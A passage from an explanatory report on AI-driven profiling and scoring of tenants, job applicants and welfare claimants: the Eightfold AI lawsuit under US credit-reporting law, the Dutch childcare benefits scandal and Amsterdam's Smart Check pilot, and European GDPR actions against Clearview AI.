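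Finally, only some errors in the profile are easy to check. Her sister could confirm that she owns the dog. But an investigator who asked the social network, as a bureau asks a lender, would learn only that the applicant had posted the photograph. She could not dispute the reliability score this way, because it is a forecast. Credit scores can also be wrong in ways that a dispute would not reveal. The CFPB found that a coding error had caused Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores, so a borrower with a correct report could still have received a wrong score.

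A law could require landlords to save the profiles for a few months and send them to rejected applicants. This would give applicants something to dispute, but it would also leave 40 sensitive files on the landlord's computer. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an applicant who received nothing could not tell whether the landlord had broken the law or had never used an agent.

The applicant could use her own AI agent to see what a landlord might find. If the agent inferred that she had a dog, she could remove the photograph or mention in her application that the dog is her sister's. But she would not know which model the landlord used or what instructions the landlord gave it, so her agent might not reveal the mistake that lost her the flat.

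## Job applicants scored without being asked

US lenders and landlords can usually get a report on someone without consent, but employers need a job applicant's written permission. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates candidates for large employers, alleging that it had scored them without this permission. Eightfold replies that the rule does not apply to it because it sells software, not reports. An employer who researches applicants with a general-purpose AI model has an even stronger argument that the rule does not apply.

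### How Eightfold rates applicants

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025, she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai" in their addresses. Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview. Their lawyers filed *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) on behalf of everyone in the US whose job application Eightfold's software had recently rated.

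The women allege that Eightfold supplements each application with the employer's records and outside data, including social media profiles, location data and activity on the applicant's devices. According to the complaint, Eightfold's own privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources, and includes inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the data it uses. But the women have not seen their profiles, so they can only presume that Eightfold collected their location and device data.

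Their account of how the rating works comes mostly from Eightfold's engineering blog and marketing. A language model first compares the applicant's past jobs and skills with the job description. It matches meanings as well as words, so it can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether the job would be a natural next step, and how likely she is to join a company of this kind. It also compares her with the hiring manager and with people who have done the job well.

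Finally, the software combines these features into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks the applicants. The women allege that employers typically look only at those near the top.

Eightfold's system learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, so it has a better basis for rating applicants than the landlord's agent has for rating tenants. But the outcomes Eightfold advertises are interviews, offers and hires, which show whom employers chose rather than how well those people did the job. A high score may mainly mean that an applicant resembles people employers have picked before, although Eightfold's engineer says the system ranks applicants by "likelihood of success".

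### What makes a rating a consumer report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a communication from a consumer reporting agency is a consumer report if it meets two conditions. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job, or for another purpose listed in the act.

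This definition is circular, because a report has to come from an agency, and an agency is a company that assembles or evaluates information to supply reports to third parties. Bussing, in *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't*, reads the act as covering almost all data collection about a person for employment decisions. That is a fair description of the subject matter, but it omits the condition that an agency must supply the information. A Match Score plainly concerns personal characteristics and helps an employer decide whom to hire, but it is harder to determine whether Eightfold is an agency.

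In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that employers build the software into their own systems and use it internally (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July, it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The women have a good answer to part of this. The act covers "assembling or evaluating", so they may not need to prove that Eightfold gathered anything about them. But they still need to show that it evaluated them to supply reports to someone else, and Eightfold can argue that an employer using the software internally is not a third party.

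The two sides may also mean different things by third-party data. It could be data on a billion other people's careers, used to train the model, or information found by looking up Erin Kistler herself. If Eightfold used only the first kind, her score came from her own application and a model trained on other people. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that a court could then regard applicants as controlling what the algorithm screens. That would overstate their control, since an applicant can choose what to put in her CV but not what the model infers from it.

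The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on worker scores was closer to the plaintiffs' view. Under that guidance, a company could be "assembling" information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or if it drew on public sources or data from other employers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that withdrawing the guidance did not change the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a court can still reach the same conclusion.

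The court may also have to consider an exemption for information solely about a person's dealings with whoever makes the report. The exemption would cover a former boss describing an employee's work, but it fits Eightfold poorly if the company adds data from elsewhere.

LinkedIn won a similar case in the same federal court, *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015). The plaintiffs argued that LinkedIn was a reporting agency because it helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues. The judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that LinkedIn gathered work histories to share them as its members wished, not to make reports. Eightfold will find it harder to argue this, because employers pay it to evaluate applicants.

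Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the hearing, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the motion as undecided on 1 October. If she denies it, the women will still have to prove their allegations.

Even if the applicants win on the law, they could recover little. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million. But in September 2026, the appeals court that covers California overturned a $140 million verdict against the telecoms company CenturyLink. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Wipes Out $140M Class Verdict Against CenturyLink*, the judges held that a company is not liable for wilful violations if its interpretation of the act was reasonable, even if customers object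 to what it did. Eightfold could make the same argument, because there is so little case law on AI ratings.

### Why employers need a signature

When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act, he described a company with dossiers on 45 million people. The dossiers covered drinking, marital discord and adultery, and much of the information came from neighbours. Congress strengthened the rules for employers in 1996, after a committee warned that errors in reports could unreasonably harm workers.

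An employer that wants a report must now tell the applicant so in a separate document and get her written authorisation. It must also certify to the agency that it has done both and will follow the remaining rules. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a description of her rights. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that none of this happened.

Requiring signed consent is more practical in hiring than in lending, where the people who most needed checking would refuse to sign. If a job applicant refuses a report, the employer can still judge them by an interview, references or a test.

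Refusing is risky, however. The act does not stop an employer from dropping an applicant who won't sign, and refusing may make her look as if she has something to hide. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that they could not opt out of Eightfold's rating without making their applications less competitive. If they win, future applicants will probably get a form to sign and face much the same choice. European regulators would rarely accept a signature given under those conditions as free consent, for the same reason that the Italian authority objected to Mevaluate's contract clauses.

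The form would still be useful, because it would tell applicants that a report existed. They would also see a copy before the employer rejected them, whereas a borrower usually learns of a bad report only after the lender has refused the loan. An employer that had to give Bhaumik time to read and dispute a report could hardly have turned her down within two days. In practice, the rule does more to help applicants correct mistakes than to give them a free choice about being scored.

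The right to see a copy of a report before an adverse decision may not help applicants whom employers never formally reject. A company that ranks 500 applicants and interviews the top ten might not decide on the other 490 until it has filled the job. The plaintiffs therefore argue that a low ranking is itself an adverse decision. If the court agreed, employers would have to send applicants copies of their reports before using the ranking. Applicants could then dispute a wrong job title fairly easily, but not an estimate of how likely they were to join the company.

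### Spokeo and the disclaimers

US regulators had already tried to apply the act to companies that profile people from online sources. Spokeo, a people-search site, combined public records with social media and other data into profiles that listed details such as age, hobbies and religion. The FTC accused it of marketing these profiles to recruiters and background-checking firms without following the act, and in 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle. This was the FTC's first case about the sale of internet and social media data for screening job applicants.

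In 2010, Spokeo changed its terms of use to forbid using its profiles for hiring. The FTC did not think this was enough, because Spokeo had not made sure that existing customers complied. In 2013, the FTC warned that a company selling background checks for employment must obey the Fair Credit Reporting Act even if it denies being a consumer reporting agency.

A company that calls itself a consumer reporting agency does not necessarily produce consumer reports. The Retail Equation, which gives shops a risk score for customers who return goods, described itself as such an agency, but Inside Class Actions (2022) reported that a court rejected the argument that its scores were consumer reports. The trade association CDIA explained that the customers who sued had undermined their own case by arguing that the shops used the scores for a purpose the act does not list.

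Many people-search sites now forbid customers from using their profiles to choose staff or tenants. A site that sincerely forbids this and does not advertise to employers has a good chance of staying outside the act. But an employer can buy a profile without saying why, and if an AI agent reads the site for the employer, the employer may never see the disclaimer.

Even a flattering error can do harm. Thomas Robins, who was out of work, complained that Spokeo's profile wrongly said he was well off and had a job and a graduate degree. He feared employers would think him overqualified. In 2016, the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court over a breach of the act's procedures unless it caused them concrete harm. An appeals court later decided that Robins met this standard. Kistler and Bhaumik may find it harder to meet, because they can't identify an error in profiles they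 have never seen.

The CFPB's withdrawn data-broker proposal would have weakened the disclaimers because it took into account how the buyer used a profile. Spokeo has since faced a more expensive claim under a different kind of law. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports a preliminary settlement with people from nine states who objected to Spokeo using their information to advertise subscriptions.

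### Employers who do their own research

Suppose a hotel in Houston has 40 applicants for a night manager job. Like the landlord, the owner uses a general-purpose AI agent to rate their reliability and interviews the five it rates highest. The applicants would have to show that someone involved was a reporting agency, and none of the cases above settles whether anyone was.

As in the landlord's case, the AI company could deny that it meant its model to produce reports on applicants. But the owner says in the request what the ratings are for, while a people-search site may not know why a customer wants a profile. If the company advertised its agent to recruiters, its position would resemble Spokeo's.

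An AI company that did not advertise its model for ranking applicants could repeat Eightfold's argument that it only provides software, and its case would be stronger because it did not build the model for that purpose. It would also struggle to carry out an agency's duties, which include checking who its customers are and what they want reports for, and showing people the information in their files. The company might have to search millions of other people's private conversations to find everything its model had written about one applicant.

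The hotel's owner is easier to blame, because the owner chose what to ask and how to use the answer. According to a Bloomberg Government commentary, an employer can have duties under the act whether a recruiter or a machine learning model makes the decision. But those duties apply only if a consumer report influenced the decision. Like the landlord, the owner supplies no report to a third party, and employers have always been free to look applicants up online without permission. If the owner paid a background-checking firm that used the same model, the firm would probably be an agency and the owner would need the applicants' written permission.

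Discrimination law can apply to both the employer and the software company, even if neither is a reporting agency. In a separate case, a court has allowed applicants to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers who use its screening tools. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that this covers what Workday's AI does, but not criteria that an employer chose. That line would be hard to draw with a general-purpose model, because an employer can choose a criterion and leave the model to interpret it, as the hotel's owner did with "reliability".

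The applicants would also have to show discrimination, and secrecy alone does not make a rating discriminatory. Evidence could be hard to get, too. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over applicants' data, because the data belongs to the employers and is in accounts that Workday is not free to open. An AI company might make the same argument about the hotel's account. If the owner ran an open-weight model on the hotel's computer, the AI company would have no data to hand over.

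So the Fair Credit Reporting Act probably makes nobody responsible for the hotel's ratings. There is a case for leaving it that way. The act regulates a trade in reports, in which one false entry can keep someone from getting many jobs, while a mistake in the owner's notes may affect only one. A rule broad enough to cover all private research would also cover an owner who asked a friend about an applicant.

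These arguments were stronger when research was expensive. In 1970, an employer who wanted dossiers on every applicant would have had to buy them from a company like the one Proxmire described. AutoProfiler, which Du and colleagues built, can profile someone for 59 cents. One employer's agent may also repeat another's mistake, as with the dog in the photograph.

A victory for Kistler and Bhaumik could even encourage employers to do their own profiling. ZwillGen expects that employers would then have to treat algorithmic scores as consumer reports, with the required forms and notices. To avoid the paperwork, an employer could replace the specialist software with a general-purpose agent. Applicants would lose their rights under the act, and the ratings might be worse, since the agent would not have learned from past hiring.

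Some states regulate employers directly. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI to make hiring decisions, whether or not a reporting agency is involved. According to Epstein Becker Green, it is unclear how much they must disclose, because the state withdrew its draft regulations in June. A Connecticut law that takes full effect in October 2027 will require written notice that names the tool and describes the data it analyses. California comes closer to requiring consent. From January 2027, employers there that let automated technology replace human judgement in employment decisions must offer an opt-out or document why an exception applies.

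These rules still depend on employers admitting that they used AI, and they do not help tenants. Texas forbids employers to use AI with the intent to discriminate, but its AI act does not require them to tell applicants when they use it. The hotel's owner could therefore rate all 40 people without telling any of them.

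## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Unlike a job applicant who refuses a background check, a family that depends on a state benefit can't apply elsewhere, so its consent would mean little. Instead of relying on consent, Dutch law lets a public body use personal data when this is necessary for its public task. The Dutch tax authority broke that rule for years while wrongly treating thousands of parents as fraudsters. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair scoring system for welfare applications, but gave up after testing it on real applicants.

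### How the tax authority scored parents

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, before officials have checked the claim. Parents may apply for care that has not happened yet, so an honest application can turn out to be wrong, and officials then reclaim the overpayment. Paying before checking also makes fraud easy. Political pressure to stop fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

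A July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes how the tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit. From 2013, a program gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The program was trained on past applications known to be correct or incorrect, and it compared new ones with them on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Officials then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could hold back payments and ask for documents, but they could not see why the program had selected someone.

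The score estimated whether an application contained a mistake, not whether the parent was dishonest. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough to make it high by itself.

The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, although news reports often said that dual nationals were at a disadvantage too. But the tax authority's fraud investigators did look up second nationalities, which the authority had illegally kept on record. Those records still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

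From 2013 to 2020, the tax authority also used a secret list of suspected fraudsters. DutchNews' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) reports that the list contained 270,000 names, including those of children. Being on the list raised a parent's score in the childcare model, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so an official's unproven suspicion could increase that score.

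### What the regulator could do

In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the Dutch data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It considered whether the tax authority needed the data for its public task, not whether parents had consented. To pass this test, the intrusion must be proportionate to the aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Storing second nationalities, using nationality in the model and using it to look for organised fraud all failed, and the last two were also discriminatory. The minister accepted these findings. The regulator later imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for the list of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022).

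The fines came long after the violations. Someone tipped off the regulator in April 2017, but that July the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits department admitted in April 2019 that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. By then the department had removed nationality from the model because it no longer helped predict mistakes.

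The regulator also could not establish how often investigators had searched for claimants by nationality. An employee had deleted the searches and given the GDPR as the reason.

### Harm from the law and from officials

The model could delay a family's payments, but most of the financial damage came from officials' later demands for repayment. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in benefit for a year and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare costs herself. If she could prove she had paid only €900, officials could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out a normal repayment plan.

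The model selected only some of the families. A special team looked for organised fraud, mostly by investigating childcare agencies, so parents could come under suspicion because of the agency they used. In two investigations, officials requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality.

Because the rules were harsh, even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed parents to ruinous debts over small mistakes. Under milder rules, the actual model would mainly have caused delays and paperwork. But the model affected who suffered, because it led officials to check non-Dutch parents more often than Dutch parents with otherwise identical applications.

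### Counting the victims

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The number of families who received compensation is a poor guide to the number harmed. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven people close to the process and on internal emails and memos. Each of these parents received €30,000 or more, so the total is at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven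 niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

Many victims are still waiting. The government wants to make an offer by the end of 2027 to everyone entitled to extra compensation. But the foundation that handles most claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. The judges thought the state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming money from a mother would hurt her children too (van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026).

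### The ruling against SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked the databases of different government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. For instance, if one agency had recorded a claimant as living alone and another had two adults registered at that person's address, SyRI could report the claimant for investigation.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court stopped SyRI, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but the state had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, so nobody outside could check them. The state also had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*,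 SyRI also posed a substantial risk of discrimination because the government used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

Civil society groups brought the case, so no claimant had to prove that SyRI had scored her. Proving this is a problem for the rejected tenants and job applicants in earlier sections, who don't know about their scores. But the groups could sue only because SyRI had a name and a law of its own. If an official privately asked an AI agent about a claimant, campaigners would have no such law to challenge.

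### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few people commit fraud. Suppose an agency scores 100,000 benefit recipients, of whom 1% commit fraud. The model catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags 800 fraudsters and 9,900 people who committed no fraud.

| | Fraudsters | Innocent people | Total |
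|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,700 flags, about 7%, are right. The model is still useful for deciding whom to check, because random checks would find a fraudster only 1% of the time. But an official who treats a flag as evidence of guilt will be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

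Catching more of the fraudsters would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the model caught all 1,000, that share would be only about 9%. It would rise to about 45% if the model still caught 800 fraudsters but wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people instead of 10%. An agency can also investigate only the very highest scores, as the Dutch tax authority did, but it will then miss most of the fraud.

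The result also depends on how common fraud is, which agencies rarely know exactly. At a fraud rate of 3%, the original model would be right about 20% of the time.

Whether 9,900 false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A letter asking for a missing payslip does little harm, but a stopped payment can leave a family unable to pay the rent, even if an official clears them a month later.

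### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations (PS News, 2023). It stopped using the scores in 2021, after outside auditors objected that people could not find out whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results.

The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told them the system was essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

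Past investigations are a risky basis for such a model because they cover only the people officials chose to investigate. If officials had checked single mothers more often than other people, they would have found more mistakes by single mothers, even if everyone made mistakes equally often. An agency can reduce this problem by also investigating some people at random.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

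Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became national news. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It estimated that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collectors.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the Smart Check model and how it was tested. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their age, gender or nationality. Staff could see which facts had led to a score. According to the city's public entry for the system, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and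 a third would make the decision.

The first version was biased all the same. The table shows four ways of comparing its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

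The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but unfair to Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The measures conflict because the share of applications that needed investigating differed between the groups. By these figures, it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. When the true rates differ, correcting one measure makes another worse. The true rates are also uncertain because staff labelled past cases subjectively, as the city admitted.

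The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It changed how much each past case counted in training. Most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals disappeared, but the gap between parents caring full-time for children and other applicants grew.

In 2023, Amsterdam tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

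A difference in base rates explains part of this. More than half of the cases used in training had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low, which it could easily have corrected. A low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed.

Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. But in November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because he did not think he could justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

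A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the experiment since early 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other data from the model after consulting the council, but went ahead without its approval. Applicants could therefore influence the system through their representatives, but neither they nor the council could refuse it. A right to appeal against a score might not have made applicants much more trusting. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which such a right only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

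### Predicting how lives turn out

A fraud model may perform badly because it was badly built or because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families repeatedly until the child was nine, and had almost 13,000 variables for each of 4,242 families.

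The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had been evicted, was in material hardship, or had a main caregiver who had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families and could use any method. The organisers then tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

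They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable formula that the organisers had prepared for comparison did almost as well. The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

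Scoring benefit claims may still work despite these results, because whether an application contains a mistake today is a narrower question than whether a family will face eviction in six years, and an official can check the answer. The results are more troubling for scores like the landlord's, which forecast how someone will behave in a future tenancy.

The contest also took place before today's language models, which might find patterns that the teams missed. More detailed data can help too. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model similar to a language model on Danish records covering millions of people, and it predicted early deaths better than existing methods. But for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the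 American study and concluded that many outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. One reason is that some of the events that matter happen after the data have been collected, as when a child's file ends at age nine and a parent falls ill four years later.

### The case for scoring claimants

An agency that gives up scoring still has to decide whom to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, which treated people equally but intruded on all of them. Relying on tip-offs can be worse. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She had to go to court to get the decision reversed.

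Caseworkers make mistakes too. According to the city's figures, more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications find nothing wrong. When the city compared its caseworkers with the first version of Smart Check, it found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept a biased process.

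A model is easier to examine than a caseworker. Amsterdam could run Smart Check on thousands of applications, change the training data and measure the effect, and journalists could check the results. The data protection authority could prove that the childcare model had used nationality because eight of the tables listing its indicators had survived. Proving that an individual official distrusted foreigners would have been much harder.

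But an audit protects claimants only if somebody acts on it. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes a newer inquiry in which the regulator questioned the legality of many algorithms the tax authority was still using. The tax authority considers it an exaggeration to report that the algorithms are illegal, because the regulator had only expressed doubts.

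General-purpose AI could also make scoring harder to audit. If a caseworker pastes an application into an AI assistant and asks whether it looks suspicious, a regulator has no table of indicators to inspect. The agency could still test the assistant by giving it thousands of past applications with fixed instructions and comparing the results for different groups. But that test would reveal little about the answers caseworkers get when they each word the question differently or also ask the assistant to look up the claimant online.

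## Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

The Dutch data protection authority could examine the tax authority's records and fine a minister who accepted its findings, but it has had no such success with Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from public web pages without asking anyone. When the authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). So far, that has been true. Authorities in five EU countries and the UK have ruled against Clearview since 2022, and its database has roughly tripled.

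### How Clearview finds a face

According to CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), a decision by the French data protection authority, Clearview's software searches public web pages and copies every picture that contains a face, including children's faces and frames from online videos. Its sources include staff pages, blogs, news sites and any social network pictures that are visible without an account.

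The software then turns measurements of each face into a string of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give similar numbers, even if the person's hair and clothes have changed. A customer, such as a police officer with a still from a security camera, uploads a picture of someone they want to identify. The software converts that face into numbers too, finds the pictures in the database with the most similar numbers, and shows them to the customer with links to the pages they came from.

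Suppose a stranger on the hovercraft photographs the nurse from the earlier sections. Clearview can search for her using only her face, whereas an agent that links forum posts to names can identify her only if she has revealed something in writing. The search might find her picture on the hospital's staff page, which gives her name, and in a friend's photos of a demonstration. In *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US appeals court points out that a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion.

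CNIL classed Clearview's search results as profiling, even though Clearview does not give people scores, because the results bring together information about a person's habits and preferences. A customer can also repeat a search later to see what has changed.

### Why people could not refuse

People can withhold consent only if they know that someone wants it. Clearview attracted little attention until the New York Times revealed its practices in January 2020, and CNIL believed in 2022 that the vast majority of the people in the database still did not know the software existed. Being careful online would not have kept them out of the database, since friends and employers also post pictures of them.

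Those who did find out had trouble exercising their rights. One French complainant had to send seven letters over more than four months before Clearview showed her the data it had on her. The company insisted on a copy of her identity document, although she had already sent a photograph and other details. Another complainant asked Clearview to delete her data and received no reply.

Under the GDPR, Clearview needed consent or another legal ground, and CNIL rejected the only plausible alternative to consent, legitimate interest. It reasoned that people who put a photograph online may expect strangers to see it, but not a company to use it for facial recognition. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) summarises a similar ruling, in which the Austrian authority found that Clearview's purpose was completely different from that of the original publication. Clearview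 therefore broke a context rule as well as a consent rule. It also broke a correction rule by obstructing requests for access and deletion.

The GDPR is stricter still about biometric data, such as the numbers Clearview computes from a face. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* argues that the exception does not apply here. Someone who posts a holiday picture has made the picture public, but not the numbers computed from it, which let a stranger find other pictures of them.

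### Public pictures and solved crimes

CNIL notes that European law gives no general permission to reuse personal data just because it is public. The opposing view is that public information is free to use. Clearview did not hack into anything, and the Americans who sued it do not allege that it did. Journalists and historians could hardly work if they needed consent for every public fact. Search engines also copy public pages without asking everyone named on them, but their users need a name to start from, while Clearview's customers can identify a passer-by whose name they do not know.

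The US district court that handled the lawsuit noted that Clearview's database had helped solve crimes and clear people of false accusations. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) describes how journalists in Germany used a similar tool to help find a terrorist after a decades-long search. Germany's governing parties then proposed letting the federal police search such databases, but legal scholars criticised the proposal as unconstitutional.

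A consent rule would defeat the purpose of police face searches, because suspects would refuse. The database must also contain innocent people's faces, since nobody knows in advance whom the police will need to identify. These are good reasons for a law that lets the police search faces under set conditions, but weaker reasons for letting a private company decide whose faces to collect and who may search them.

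Searches can also lead the police to the wrong person. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes how the Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person. The regulator ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. That case did not involve Clearview, whose far larger database gives more opportunity for such errors. If a program wrongly matched one picture in a billion, a search of 600,000 pictures would almost never produce a false match, but a search of 60 billion would produce about 60.

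### Decisions in Europe and the UK

The GDPR normally lets one national authority take the lead against a company that operates in several EU countries, but only if the company has a base in the EU. Clearview has none, so each authority had to act separately and could protect only people in its own country.

The table lists the main decisions. The details for Italy, Greece and the second French decision come from the EDPB's website notices *Facial recognition* (2022), *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) and *Facial recognition* (2023). Homo Digitalis (2022), the digital rights group behind the Greek complaint, describes the order in that case. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* covers the Netherlands, and the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) the UK.

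| Date | Country | Main legal basis | Fine | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2022 | Italy | GDPR Articles 5, 6 and 9: no legal ground, unlawful use of biometric data | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data, appoint an EU representative | Not paid, data not deleted |
| May 2022 | UK | GDPR and UK GDPR | £7.5 million | Enforcement notice | Clearview appealed |
| 13 July 2022 | Greece | GDPR Articles 5, 6 and 9 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data | Not paid |
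| 17 October 2022 | France | GDPR Articles 6, 12, 15, 17 and 31: no legal ground, obstructed access and deletion, failure to cooperate | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal ground, delete data | Not paid, no proof of compliance |
| 13 April 2023 | France | Failure to comply with the 2022 order | €5.2 million | None new | Not paid |
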